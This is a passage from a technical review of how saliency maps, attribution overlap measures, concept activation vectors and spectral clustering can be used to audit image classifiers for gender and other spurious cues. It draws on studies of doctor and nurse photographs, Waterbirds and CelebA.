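The simplest method is to have a person look at each map and record what it marks. Tong and Kagal did this for five models, using 50 photographs for each of four combinations of gender and occupation, or 1,000 maps. (The next section gives their counts.) When a map highlighted several features, they called it unbiased only if the highlighted area did not significantly overlap anything on the list. A person can tell a hijab from a surgical cap and doesn't need segmentation masks. But deciding whether an overlap is significant takes judgement, and seeing whether the photograph shows a man or a woman could influence the coder. Coders should at least not know which model produced the map, and a second coder should repeat a sample so that the auditor can report how often they agree. Coding the maps takes about as long as labelling the photographs for a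 sensitive attribute, and those labels would let the auditor calculate subgroup accuracy directly.

The pointing game replaces the coder's judgement with a fixed rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, take the hottest point of the map and count a hit if it falls inside the target region and a miss otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

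"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" introduced the pointing game to test how well maps locate objects, but an auditor can also use it to count how often a map's highest-scoring point falls on the face, the hair, the coat or the stethoscope. The method needs no threshold, but it ignores the rest of the map. If the highest score is 0.51 on the face and 0.49 on the coat, the image counts only towards the face.

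Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, while CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, scored 80.8%. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other kind of object in the picture, the scores were 42.6% and 61.9%. An auditor should therefore work out how often the centre of the photograph falls on a face before treating a high count as evidence. The original game also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalising coarse maps. In a portrait, that margin could let a point on the collar count as a hit on the face.

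### The share of the map inside a region

A fuller measure adds up all the heat inside the mask and divides it by the heat in the whole image. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this relevance mass accuracy. For a map with value $H_p$ at pixel $p$ and a region $R$, it is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} H_p}{\sum_{p} H_p}$$

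*Score-CAM* (2019) uses the same calculation with bounding boxes under the name "energy-based pointing game". The share is easy to interpret, and the shares of non-overlapping regions add up to 100% if the background counts as a region.

The formula assumes that every value is positive. If a map has both positive and negative values, they can cancel in the denominator and produce a share above 100% or below zero, so the auditor should calculate a separate share for each sign. A blank map has no share because its total is zero. Arras and colleagues found some blank Grad-CAM maps and discarded them, which was reasonable for comparing methods. Discarding them in an audit could distort the result, since blank maps may be more common for one class or gender, so the auditor should report how many occur in each subgroup.

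A few extreme pixels can also dominate the sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports that this is why plain gradient maps scored best on this measure for one network. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so extreme pixels matter less for them. The alternative, which Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy, depends only on how the pixels rank. If the mask has $K$ pixels, it is the fraction of the image's $K$ hottest pixels that lie inside the mask.

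Region size is a bigger difficulty. To expose stereotypes in image generators, Datta and colleagues had them alter AI-generated faces to "look gay" or "look straight". They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and measured how much of its Integrated Gradients attribution fell on each part of the face. For female-presenting faces made to "look gay", hair received 49% of the attribution, skin 35% and eyes 0.3%. For the corresponding male-presenting faces, hair received 27%. They conclude that hair contributes more to the classifier's decision for women. That may be true, but they describe no correction for area, and women with long hair have more pixels of hair. The eyes' small share could also reflect their small area.

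One correction is to compare the average heat per pixel inside and outside the region, as *Analyzing Classifiers* does. If a face covers 20% of a picture and receives 40% of the heat, its pixels are on average 2.7 times as hot as the rest. But averages favour small regions. *EmoCAM* (Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens, 2024) ranked objects by the average heat inside their boxes to find out what an emotion-recognition network responds to. In one photograph the subject's ear ranked first because its small box happened to lie in a hot area, although the ear was clearly not the most important part. Since totals favour large regions, an auditor should report both the total and the average, along with the area of each region.

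### Overlap and its thresholds

Researchers often use intersection over union (IoU) to compare two outlines. They divide the area inside both by the area inside at least one, which gives 1 for identical outlines and 0 for ones that don't overlap. A heatmap has no outline, so they first choose a cut-off and keep only the pixels above it.

The cut-off has a large effect on the measured overlap. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared maps from a skin-cancer classifier with outlines of the lesions in 500 images. With each map scaled from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.186 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.067 at 0.7. The highest-scoring method also changed, from XRAI at 0.3 to LIME at 0.7. There is no agreed cut-off. *CAMAL* (2026) uses 0.7 for overlap, while Doulfoukar and colleagues used 0.3 for their average heat, which they chose by looking at a limited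 set of images.

Aksoy avoids choosing a single cut-off by calculating IoU at 19 of them and taking the area under the curve. By this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.171 on large lesions and 0.046 on small ones. A small cue such as a stethoscope could therefore score far below a large one such as a coat, even if the network relied equally on both.

IoU also rewards a map for covering the whole region. Arras and colleagues criticise this because a classifier may need only part of an object. If a network recognises women by their fringes, a correct map would mark only the fringe and have a low IoU with the whole hair region.

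### Attention-IoU

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, designed a version that needs no cut-off and can compare a map with a mask or with another map. It first divides each map by its own total, so that the values add up to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the two results, the score is

$$\text{Attention-IoU}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_p a_p b_p}{\sum_p \left(\frac{a_p + b_p}{2}\right)^2}$$

The numerator is large when both maps have high values at the same pixels, and the denominator serves as the union. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The score doesn't change when a map is multiplied by a constant or when both maps are enlarged together.

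If the face fills the first two of an image's four cells, the mask is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) after division by its total. A saliency map of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) gives a numerator of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. Averaging the two maps cell by cell gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and the squares of these averages add up to 0.415. The score is 0.40 / 0.415, or about 0.96. The table adds three other maps.

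| Saliency map | Hottest cell on the face? | Share on the face | Attention-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | Yes | 80% | 0.96 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | No | 20% | 0.38 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Tie | 50% | 0.80 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | 100% | 0.80 |

The last two rows show a weakness of Attention-IoU. A completely flat map, which gives no information about the face, scores 0.80. A map with all its heat on one part of the face gets the same score, because Attention-IoU, like ordinary IoU, is lower when part of the region is left cold. The share easily distinguishes the two maps.

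The score of a flat map also depends on the size of the region. For a region that covers a fraction $f$ of the image, the formula reduces to $4f/(3f+1)$, which gives 0.08 for eyes that cover 2% of the picture and 0.57 for hair that covers 25%. Scores for eyes and hair are therefore not comparable, although Serianni and colleagues describe the measure as size invariant, which is true when both maps grow or shrink together. An auditor can compare two models on the same region, or compare each score with that of a flat map. The same baseline is useful for ordinary IoU. In *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations*, a mask that covered the whole image scored 0.605 and the real maps scored 0.198 when the target was the scene, which fills most of a picture.

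Serianni and colleagues use the formula for two scores. The mask score compares the map for a target class with a region mask, as in the example, and averages the result over all test images. They shrink the mask to the map's coarse grid. The heatmap score needs no masks because it compares two saliency maps for the same image, such as the maps for "wearing lipstick" and "male". If these two maps nearly coincide, the network may be using signs of gender to detect lipstick.

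*SegDebias* (2025) uses the name Attention-IoU for a different calculation from that of Serianni and colleagues, so their scores are not comparable. *SegDebias* keeps the smallest set of patches that holds half of the heat and measures their overlap with the mask.

### Validation on Waterbirds

To test whether the mask score responds to a known bias, Serianni and colleagues used Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. They varied the share of training birds on the matching background from 50%, where the background carries no information about the class, to 100%, where it always predicts the class. In the test images, background and class were uncorrelated. They averaged the results over 20 networks.

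| | 50% matching | 100% matching | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask score for the bird | 0.72 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.81 | 0.21 | 74% |

The mask score fell as the bias grew, and the background score rose. A second type of network, EfficientNetV2, showed a very similar pattern. This is good evidence that the measure detects a strong bias when the cue and the object are in different places.

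The researchers go further and write that the fall in the mask score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy. Their own figures contradict this, since a proportional fall would have left the mask score at about 0.19, not 0.42. There is also little reason to expect the two to fall in proportion, because the mask score averages over all test images, while worst-group accuracy covers only the subgroup with the lowest accuracy. Even a flat map, which is useless, would score 0.42 rather than zero for a bird that covers about 15% of the picture.

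At 100%, the networks misclassified 79% of the birds in the worst subgroup, far more than random guessing would. Someone who saw only that the mask score had dropped by two fifths could easily underestimate this error rate. The score can help rank models by how much they attend to the bird, but it cannot replace subgroup accuracy.

### Lipstick, eyeglasses and hair in CelebA

Serianni and colleagues then used real faces from CelebA. Their paper gives the dataset's size as 2,022,599 images, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because Park and He analysed the full collection and count 202,599. The error doesn't affect the results, which come from the 30,000 photographs with masks.

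The pattern from Waterbirds did not hold. Across 17 attributes with a corresponding mask, such as eyeglasses and lipstick, the mask score did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy. For example, the networks were fairly accurate on lipstick even for the worst subgroup, although the mask score for the mouth was low. A low mask score is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor predictor of which subgroups will have low accuracy.

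The heatmap scores are more informative. The table shows how closely each attribute's map matched the map for "male", and the absolute correlation between the network's predictions for that attribute and for "male".

| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Heatmap score with "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
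| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Black hair had the lowest score of the 40 attributes, 0.63, so a reader should compare these figures with about 0.63 rather than zero.

The clearest case is lipstick, whose maps should mark the mouth but also marked the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, much as the maps for "male" did. Almost nobody labelled male in CelebA wears lipstick, so a network can predict its absence from any sign that a face is male. Together, the maps and this correlation are good evidence that the networks did so.

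For moustaches, the score was 0.94 for people not labelled male and 0.82 to 0.84 for men. That makes sense, because recognising a woman is enough to rule out a moustache in nearly every case, while for a man the network has to look for one. An average over all the photographs would have hidden this difference.

Eyeglasses seem to be a false positive, because their score is high (0.86) although wearing glasses has little to do with gender in this dataset. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the two maps coincided only because glasses sit over the eyes, which also help to indicate gender. To test this, they trained separate networks to recognise "male", one set using only photographs with glasses and the other using only photographs without them. With glasses present, the map for "male" moved mostly to the mouth. The researchers reasoned that it would have stayed around the eyes if the glasses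 themselves had indicated gender. Shared location is the best explanation, but the test used new networks, so it doesn't directly show why the maps coincided in the original ones.

Blond and wavy hair occupy the same region and have similar correlations with "male", but the maps for blond hair resembled those for "male" more than the maps for wavy hair did, mainly around the eyes and nose. The researchers trained new networks on subsets of the data in which the correlation between hair and gender ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, keeping the number of photographs constant. For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation weakened, with a rank correlation of 0.785 between the two. For blond hair, the rank correlation was 0.007, so weakening the correlation between hair and gender had no detectable effect on the score.

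Serianni and colleagues infer that blond hair has a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature linked to both blondness and gender, and they warn that rebalancing the data might not remove the bias. The experiment supports the warning better than the inference, because they did not identify the feature and the correlation never reached zero. The network could also be using the eye region as valid evidence of hair colour, since blond people often have pale eyebrows. Its map would then resemble the map for "male" however the researchers balanced the data.

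### Different cues in the same place

All of these measures compare locations, so if heat falls on the hair, the score is the same whether the network is responding to its length, colour, curl or parting. Heat on the face could come from skin colour, wrinkles, make-up, a beard or the shape of the jaw. An auditor who reports that "the model uses the face" has therefore not said whether the problem concerns gender, age or race. Park and He had this problem with their "attractive" classifier. For older men, the average map was hottest on the upper forehead, which might reflect a receding hairline, grey hair or lines in the skin, and they rightly do not choose among these explanations.

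The same applies to regions listed as acceptable. A map would mark a doctor's coat whether the network recognises the coat by its cut or responds to any white clothing, but a network of the second kind may misclassify a nurse in a white tunic. In a second dataset, of basketball and volleyball players, Tong and Kagal treated the jersey as suspect when auditing for jersey colour, though most people would consider it a fair cue to the sport. Heat on the jersey indicated bias if the network was responding to its colour, but the map does not show which property of the jersey the network used. Tong and Kagal also note that people examining maps would miss biases that affect the whole picture, such as lighting or image quality, because they expect to find an object.

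An auditor can recover some of the missing information by choosing test images carefully. For example, the auditor can compare dark-skinned and light-skinned women in the same occupation. If the saliency maps mark the face equally in both groups but the network makes many more errors on one, skin colour, or something that varies with it, is a plausible cue. To separate hair length from hair colour, the auditor would need real or edited photographs in which only one of the two varies.

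## Comparing a biased model with a balanced one

If an auditor finds that 19% of a classifier's saliency maps mark the face or hair, they need the corresponding figure from a balanced model, trained on data in which gender no longer predicts the label. Even the maps of a model with no gender bias mark the face in some photographs, so the auditor can't tell from the 19% alone whether the rate is high.

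### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two models should differ only in the gender ratio within each class of their training data. They should have the same architecture, starting weights, number of training images and proportion of doctors to nurses. That proportion is easy to overlook, because adding male nurses and female doctors can change the size of the classes as well as the gender ratio.

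Both models should then receive the same test photographs, some of which must contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to use a red patch to tell sheep from cows. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and no saliency map of that photograph could mark the missing patch. Varying the correlation between the cue and the label also helps. *What is Missing?* (2026) tests models on three sets of images, in which the correlation is the same as in training, absent or reversed. A model that relies on the cue should do well on the first set and worst on the third.

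The map settings should also match across the two models. If the auditor explains whichever class each model predicts, a photograph on which the models disagree gives a nurse map from one and a doctor map from the other, so it is better to compute both maps for both models. The saliency method, layer and cut-off should also be the same. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) measured the overlap between maps and labelled objects for up to 195 ImageNet classifiers. The models' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so comparing a gradient map from one model with a Grad-CAM map from another would mostly measure the difference between methods. The auditor should also keep the unscaled map values.

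Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number. They average the heat inside a region over many images, giving $G$, and subtract one model's average from the other's:

$$\text{contrast} = G(\text{model 1}) - G(\text{model 2})$$

They were testing saliency methods, so they left out images that the models misclassified. An auditor should keep those images, since they include the female doctors whom the network classifies as nurses.

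Each kind of model also needs several training runs. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to recognise smiles on the same balanced selection of CelebA photographs. Each reached 92% or 93% accuracy, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 84% of images for the first network, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second network's maps peaked mostly on the nose. An auditor who trained only one network per condition could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the training data.

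On some tasks, scores vary much less between training runs. In the Waterbirds experiment, Serianni and colleagues found that the mask score for the bird had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03 across 20 networks, while the strongest bias lowered its average by 0.30, so a few runs would have been enough to detect the drop. An auditor can't know in advance how much the scores will vary between runs, and adding photographs won't help, because even 200 maps from one network reflect only one training run.

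### Why an auditor usually has no baseline

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, point out that curated data, group labels and retraining may be unavailable once a model is in use. An auditor who examines a company's classifier typically has the finished model and some test photographs. Training a balanced version would require the original data or something close to it, gender labels, and enough photographs of female doctors and male nurses to break the correlation between gender and profession.

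A balanced model taken from elsewhere makes a poor comparison, because saliency maps differ between architectures and even between training runs, as they did for the smile networks. The main evidence of how large a difference to expect therefore comes from experiments in which researchers train both models themselves.

### Five models with different gender ratios

*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, by Tong and Kagal, has the most direct experiment for occupations. They collected 200 photographs for each subgroup of doctors and nurses, and used this collection to fine-tune five copies of AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. Across the five models, the ratio of men to women among the doctors ranged from 1:0 (all men) to 0:1 (all women), and the ratio among the nurses was the reverse. They kept skin colour balanced throughout. The table gives the accuracies in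 per cent, with one column for each model.

| Test photographs | 1:0 model | 3:1 model | 1:1 model | 1:3 model | 0:1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 81.0 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| Female doctors | 62.8 | 72.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 86.0 |
| Male nurses | 57.0 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Female nurses | 77.5 | 79.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 53.5 |
| Average of the four groups | 69.6 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
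| Average on test data with the training bias | 79.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 86.0 |

The last row shows the validation problem again. The two most biased models beat the balanced one on test data as skewed as their training data.

Tong and Kagal summarise unfairness as the accuracy gap between men and women, averaged over the two occupations. This average gap was 19.4 points for the 1:0 model. They report 2.0 points for the balanced model, but that seems to be a mistake, because the calculation that reproduces the other four gaps gives 4.0, which is still small.

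They coded 200 Grad-CAM maps per model, 50 from each group, and counted those that marked a feature on their gender list, such as the face or hair. These are called "face maps" below. Each cell gives the number of face maps with a wrong prediction, out of all face maps in that group.

| Men to women among doctors | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
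| 1:0 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 1 of 9 | 19 of 38 |
| 3:1 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 11 of 40 |
| 1:1 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 32 |
| 1:3 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 13 | 8 of 36 |
| 0:1 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 9 of 12 | 14 of 38 |

(The paper prints 13 of 40 for the 3:1 model, but its own columns add up to 11.)

The 1:0 model had 38 face maps and the balanced model had 32, or 19% against 16%. If the maps are independent, the standard error of that difference is

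$$\sqrt{0.175 \times 0.825 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}\right)} = 0.038$$

where 0.175 is the share of face maps in both models combined. The difference of 0.03 gives a z-score of about 0.8, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Detecting a true difference of this size, with an 80% chance of success, would take roughly 2,500 maps per model. Nor did the count rise steadily with the bias. The 3:1 model had the most face maps of all, although its accuracy gap was only 3.7 points.

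Subgroup accuracy detected the bias far better with a similar amount of material. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 128 photographs for each combination of gender and occupation. If the test sets were that size, the 1:0 model's gap of 19.4 points is almost five standard errors from zero.

The saliency maps may have been unusually alike because Tong and Kagal froze AlexNet's convolutional layers during training. All five models therefore produce exactly the same feature maps for a given photograph, and only the weights that Grad-CAM gives to those feature maps can differ. If the researchers had retrained the whole network, the biased model could have developed new filters for hair or faces, and the saliency maps might have differed more.

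### Combining the maps with the errors

The models differ much more clearly in their error rates on photographs with face maps. The 1:0 model misclassified 19 of its 38 such photographs and the balanced model 7 of its 32, a difference with a z-score of about 2.4. The 1:0 model's lower accuracy explains only part of this difference. If the coded photographs were typical of the test set, the 1:0 model was wrong on 50% of photographs with face maps and about 26% of those whose maps marked something else, while the balanced model was wrong on about 22% of each group.

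The pattern is clearer when the subgroups are separated. The 1:0 model had seen no female doctors or male nurses in training, and it misclassified 15 of the 19 images of them that had face maps. For male doctors and female nurses, it misclassified only 4 of 19. The pattern is reversed for the 0:1 model, which misclassified 11 of the 18 images with face maps for male doctors and female nurses, and 3 of 20 for female doctors and male nurses.

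A map alone isn't enough to make this distinction. If a network relies on gender, its maps may well highlight the face both for a male doctor it classifies correctly and for a female doctor it misclassifies, so both add one to the count. Reliance on gender should produce errors mainly for people who go against the correlation in the training data, and the errors on images whose maps highlighted the face involved such people, but this is still indirect evidence. Tong and Kagal show an image of a male nurse for which two models, both biased towards male doctors, made different predictions although both maps highlighted the face.

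They tried three ways of turning the counts into a measure of bias:

- Metric 1 is the share of all examined maps that mark the face and come with a wrong prediction.
- Metric 2 is the share of all examined maps that mark the face, whether the prediction is right or wrong.
- Metric 3 takes the error rate among face maps, finds the difference between men and women in each occupation, and averages the two differences.

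For the 1:0 model, metric 3 compares 30% for male doctors with 87.5% for female doctors, and 72.7% for male nurses with 11.1% for female nurses. The differences are 57.5 and 61.6 points, which average 59.6. The next table shows the published values and a fourth metric from a different method.

| Men to women among doctors | Accuracy gap | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 (TCAV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
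| 1:0 | 19.4 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

Metric 3 tracks the accuracy gap best, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the five models, compared with 0.7 for metric 1 and 0.4 for metric 2. Five models are too few to rank the metrics with much confidence. Metric 3 is also noisy, because some subgroups have only six or eight face maps and a single prediction can change an error rate by more than ten points. To use it, the auditor must also know each person's gender, which removes the main reason for using maps instead of subgroup accuracy. Tong and Kagal conclude that all three metrics do worse than labelling the photographs when only one attribute is in question.

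The summary in Tong (2020), *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, is somewhat more favorable to the maps. It finds that explanations help to detect bias in most scenarios but are noisy and estimate its degree poorly. For Grad-CAM on doctors and nurses, the evidence for these weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that the maps help to detect bias.

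### Testing with concept vectors

Metric 4 comes from testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV produces a score for a whole class, not a heatmap. The user defines a concept, such as "woman", by supplying photographs that show it and others that don't. The method records one layer's activations for both sets and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

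For each photograph $x$ of the target class, the method then calculates how fast the class score $h$ changes as the activations $f(x)$ move a little in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 90% for "woman" and "nurse" would mean that moving towards "woman" raises the nurse score in 90% of photographs of nurses. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different counterexamples, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 50%. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used ImageNet networks.

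Tong and Kagal built concepts for men and women from 100 photographs each. Metric 4 is the difference between the two TCAV scores, averaged over doctors and nurses. The balanced model scored 6.5 and the four biased models scored 32.5 or more, a much clearer separation than the count of face maps gave. But the metric hardly reflected the degree of bias. The 3:1 model scored higher than the 0:1 model, although its accuracy gap was seven times smaller. This is probably because TCAV uses only the sign of $S(x)$, so a tiny effect of gender on a photograph counts as much as a decisive one.

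The individual scores also raise doubts. Tong and Kagal used the opposite gender as counterexamples, so the vectors for "man" and "woman" should point in nearly opposite directions, and their scores for one class should add up to about 100%. In the balanced model, their scores for the doctor class were 89% and 82%. In the 1:0 model, whose training nurses were all women, "man" scored 98% for the nurse class and "woman" only 56%, the reverse of what the bias should produce. Perhaps Tong and Kagal used the doctor score for both classes, but they don't say so. Metric 4 is therefore weaker evidence for TCAV than it appears in the table.

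The choice of concept photographs also matters. Head-and-shoulders portraits worked poorly because the test images showed more of the body. The replacement photographs showed mostly white people, so the gender concepts partly measured race, which raised the gender concepts' scores for volleyball players in a second dataset. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this mixing of concepts as one of three general weaknesses of concept vectors. The other two are that a vector's effect may differ between layers and that the vector may depend on where the concept appears in the image.

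### Two biases in one model

Maps would be more useful if they could reveal several cues at once. A person has to label photographs separately for gender, jersey colour and every other suspect attribute, but a single map could show which of them matters. Tong and Kagal tested this by training a model on photographs of basketball and volleyball players. Men and red jerseys were over-represented to the same degree in the basketball class.

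Most of the maps marked the jersey and shorts, and few marked the face or head. Jersey colour caused the larger gap in accuracy, so the maps correctly pointed to the stronger bias. But the researchers found it difficult to estimate the effect of gender from the same maps. An auditor with no labels might have corrected for jersey colour and missed the gender bias. The comparison covers only one model and one pair of cues, but it tests the situation in which maps should have the greatest advantage over labels.

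### Balancing the classes in CelebA

Zhang and colleagues compared two networks that recognise 40 facial attributes in CelebA photographs. They balanced something different from Tong and Kagal. Many attributes are rare, and only 6.5% of the training photographs are labelled as showing eyeglasses. The first network learned from the data as they were. The second had the same architecture and training schedule, but mistakes on the rarer answer counted for more. If a share $p$ of the photographs has an attribute, and $p$ is below one half, the weight on those photographs is

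$$w = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is about 14 for eyeglasses. This evens out "yes" and "no" for each attribute but does not remove correlations between attributes, such as the one between lipstick and gender. The second network is therefore class-weighted, and not a balanced model in the sense used for doctors and nurses.

For each attribute, the researchers drew a mask of the region where they expected to find evidence, then measured the share of Grad-CAM heat inside it across 10,458 frontal faces. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary network and the second for the class-weighted one.

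| Attribute (share of photographs) | Errors on the rarer answer | Errors on the commoner answer | Heat in the expected region, rarer answer | Heat in the expected region, commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (48%) | 7%, 7% | 6%, 6% | 56%, 55% | 55%, 65% |
| Necklace (12%) | 51%, 15% | 4%, 23% | 63%, 58% | 2%, 30% |
| Eyeglasses (6.5%) | 1.8%, 1.3% | 0.2%, 0.7% | 71%, 77% | 0.1%, 57% |
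| Moustache (4%) | 51%, 3% | 1%, 8% | 42%, 51% | 0.4%, 57% |
| Young (78%) | 30%, 15% | 6%, 14% | 96%, 90% | 33%, 73% |

The ordinary network's saliency maps for the common answers highlighted the corners of the image or were blank, while its maps for the rare answers looked sensible despite much higher error rates. Zhang and colleagues had expected the network to learn good features for the common answers, which were the most frequent in training and which it got right most often. They infer that the network gives the common answer by default, through the constant in its final layer, and that it uses the corners as a second constant because they contain nothing relevant. When the network was trained with class weighting, the maps no longer highlighted the corners.

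The researchers call the ordinary network's evidence for common answers dubious, which seems too harsh for eyeglasses. A network that answers "no glasses" unless it finds glasses follows a sound rule, and this one made very few errors of either kind. The numbers also depend partly on the researchers' decision to count a blank map as having 0% of its heat in the expected region. HiResCAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, put 14% of the heat for "not bald" in the expected region, compared with 0.1% for Grad-CAM. The comparison used only one network of each kind, but the same pattern recurred across most of the unbalanced attributes, so a fluke of a single run probably doesn't explain it.

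If nine in ten of an occupation classifier's training photographs showed doctors, the classifier might predict "doctor" by default, and its doctor maps could be blank even if it used hairstyle to identify nurses. Balancing the classes could then make the model fairer, yet an audit could find more maps that highlight faces.

The two studies show that counting the maps that highlight a suspect region can mislead in either direction. Tong and Kagal's balanced model had nearly as many face maps as their most biased one, and the maps for Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network showed almost no heat on the expected part of the face for its common answers. The maps became informative when the researchers compared them with error rates. In the doctor and nurse study, the errors showed which face maps were a concern. In CelebA, the maps suggested why a network with excellent accuracy on "no moustache"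 missed half of the moustaches.

### Stronger cues and newer comparisons

Maps track the difference between two models much better when the cue is large and separate from the real evidence. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into photographs of ten kinds of scene and varied how many classes had dogs. When only the bamboo forests had one, removing it cut accuracy on them from 97% to 78%. When every class had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The difference between models in Grad-CAM heat on the dog closely tracked these falls in accuracy, as did TCAV. Guided Backpropagation barely changed. Compared with Tong and Kagal, Yang and Kim used a much bigger cue, retrained every layer, and measured the heat numerically instead of coding each map yes or no.

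Bang and colleagues tested something closer to a real social cue by selecting CelebA training photographs so that black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The biased network was 94% accurate on test data with a similar skew, but only 15% and 47% accurate on the two rare combinations of hair and expression. The hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in none of the images, compared with 26% for a network trained on balanced data.

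The maps pointed to a real fault without any labels for hair colour. However, the same researchers also trained three smile networks on balanced data, and the maps for one of them peaked on the mouth in only 0.2% of images, although that network was 92% accurate. The two experiments outlined the mouth differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a map that avoids the mouth can't by itself distinguish a network that relies on hair colour from one that recognises smiles by the nose and cheeks. Measuring how often the maps peak on the hair would have been a more direct test.

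Most real biases are also weaker than 100 to 1. In the search results that Selvaraju and colleagues used, 78% of the doctors were men, which is close to the ratio in Tong and Kagal's 3:1 model. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) varies the strength of a bias in networks that distinguish cats from dogs. When every cat in the training data had a watermark, most of the strongest values in the gradient maps fell on the watermark area. When only half of the cats had one, the network still misclassified many cats without a watermark as dogs, but very few of the maps for those cats highlighted the area where the watermark would have been.

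## Finding unexpected cues and confirming them

An auditor has to know which attribute to balance before training a balanced model, and needs a mask for a region before measuring the saliency on it, so neither method helps with a cue that nobody has thought of. A cue that affects one photograph in twenty is also easy to miss when an auditor looks through hundreds of maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the maps into groups, so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each.

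### Grouping the maps of one class

The auditor starts by computing a saliency map for every photograph of one class, with that class as the target. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), then shrank each map to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the later steps, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

The next step builds a graph in which each map is a point. SpRAy links two maps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 7 for 1,000 maps. The matrix $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they aren't. A second matrix, $D$, has the number of links of each map on its diagonal. Their difference is the graph Laplacian:

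$$L = D - W$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ show how many groups there are, because $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group that has no links to the rest. Suppose there are four maps, with links joining the first to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Groups of real maps are rarely this separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and the auditor looks at photographs from each group alongside their maps.

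The eigenvalues can also help in choosing which classes to inspect first, since maps that split into distinct groups may mean that the classifier reaches the same answer in several ways. But the eigenvalues can't show whether any of those ways is a problem. For the class "nurse", maps that mark long hair would form just as distinct a group as maps that mark stethoscopes.

### Source tags on horses and borders around aeroplanes

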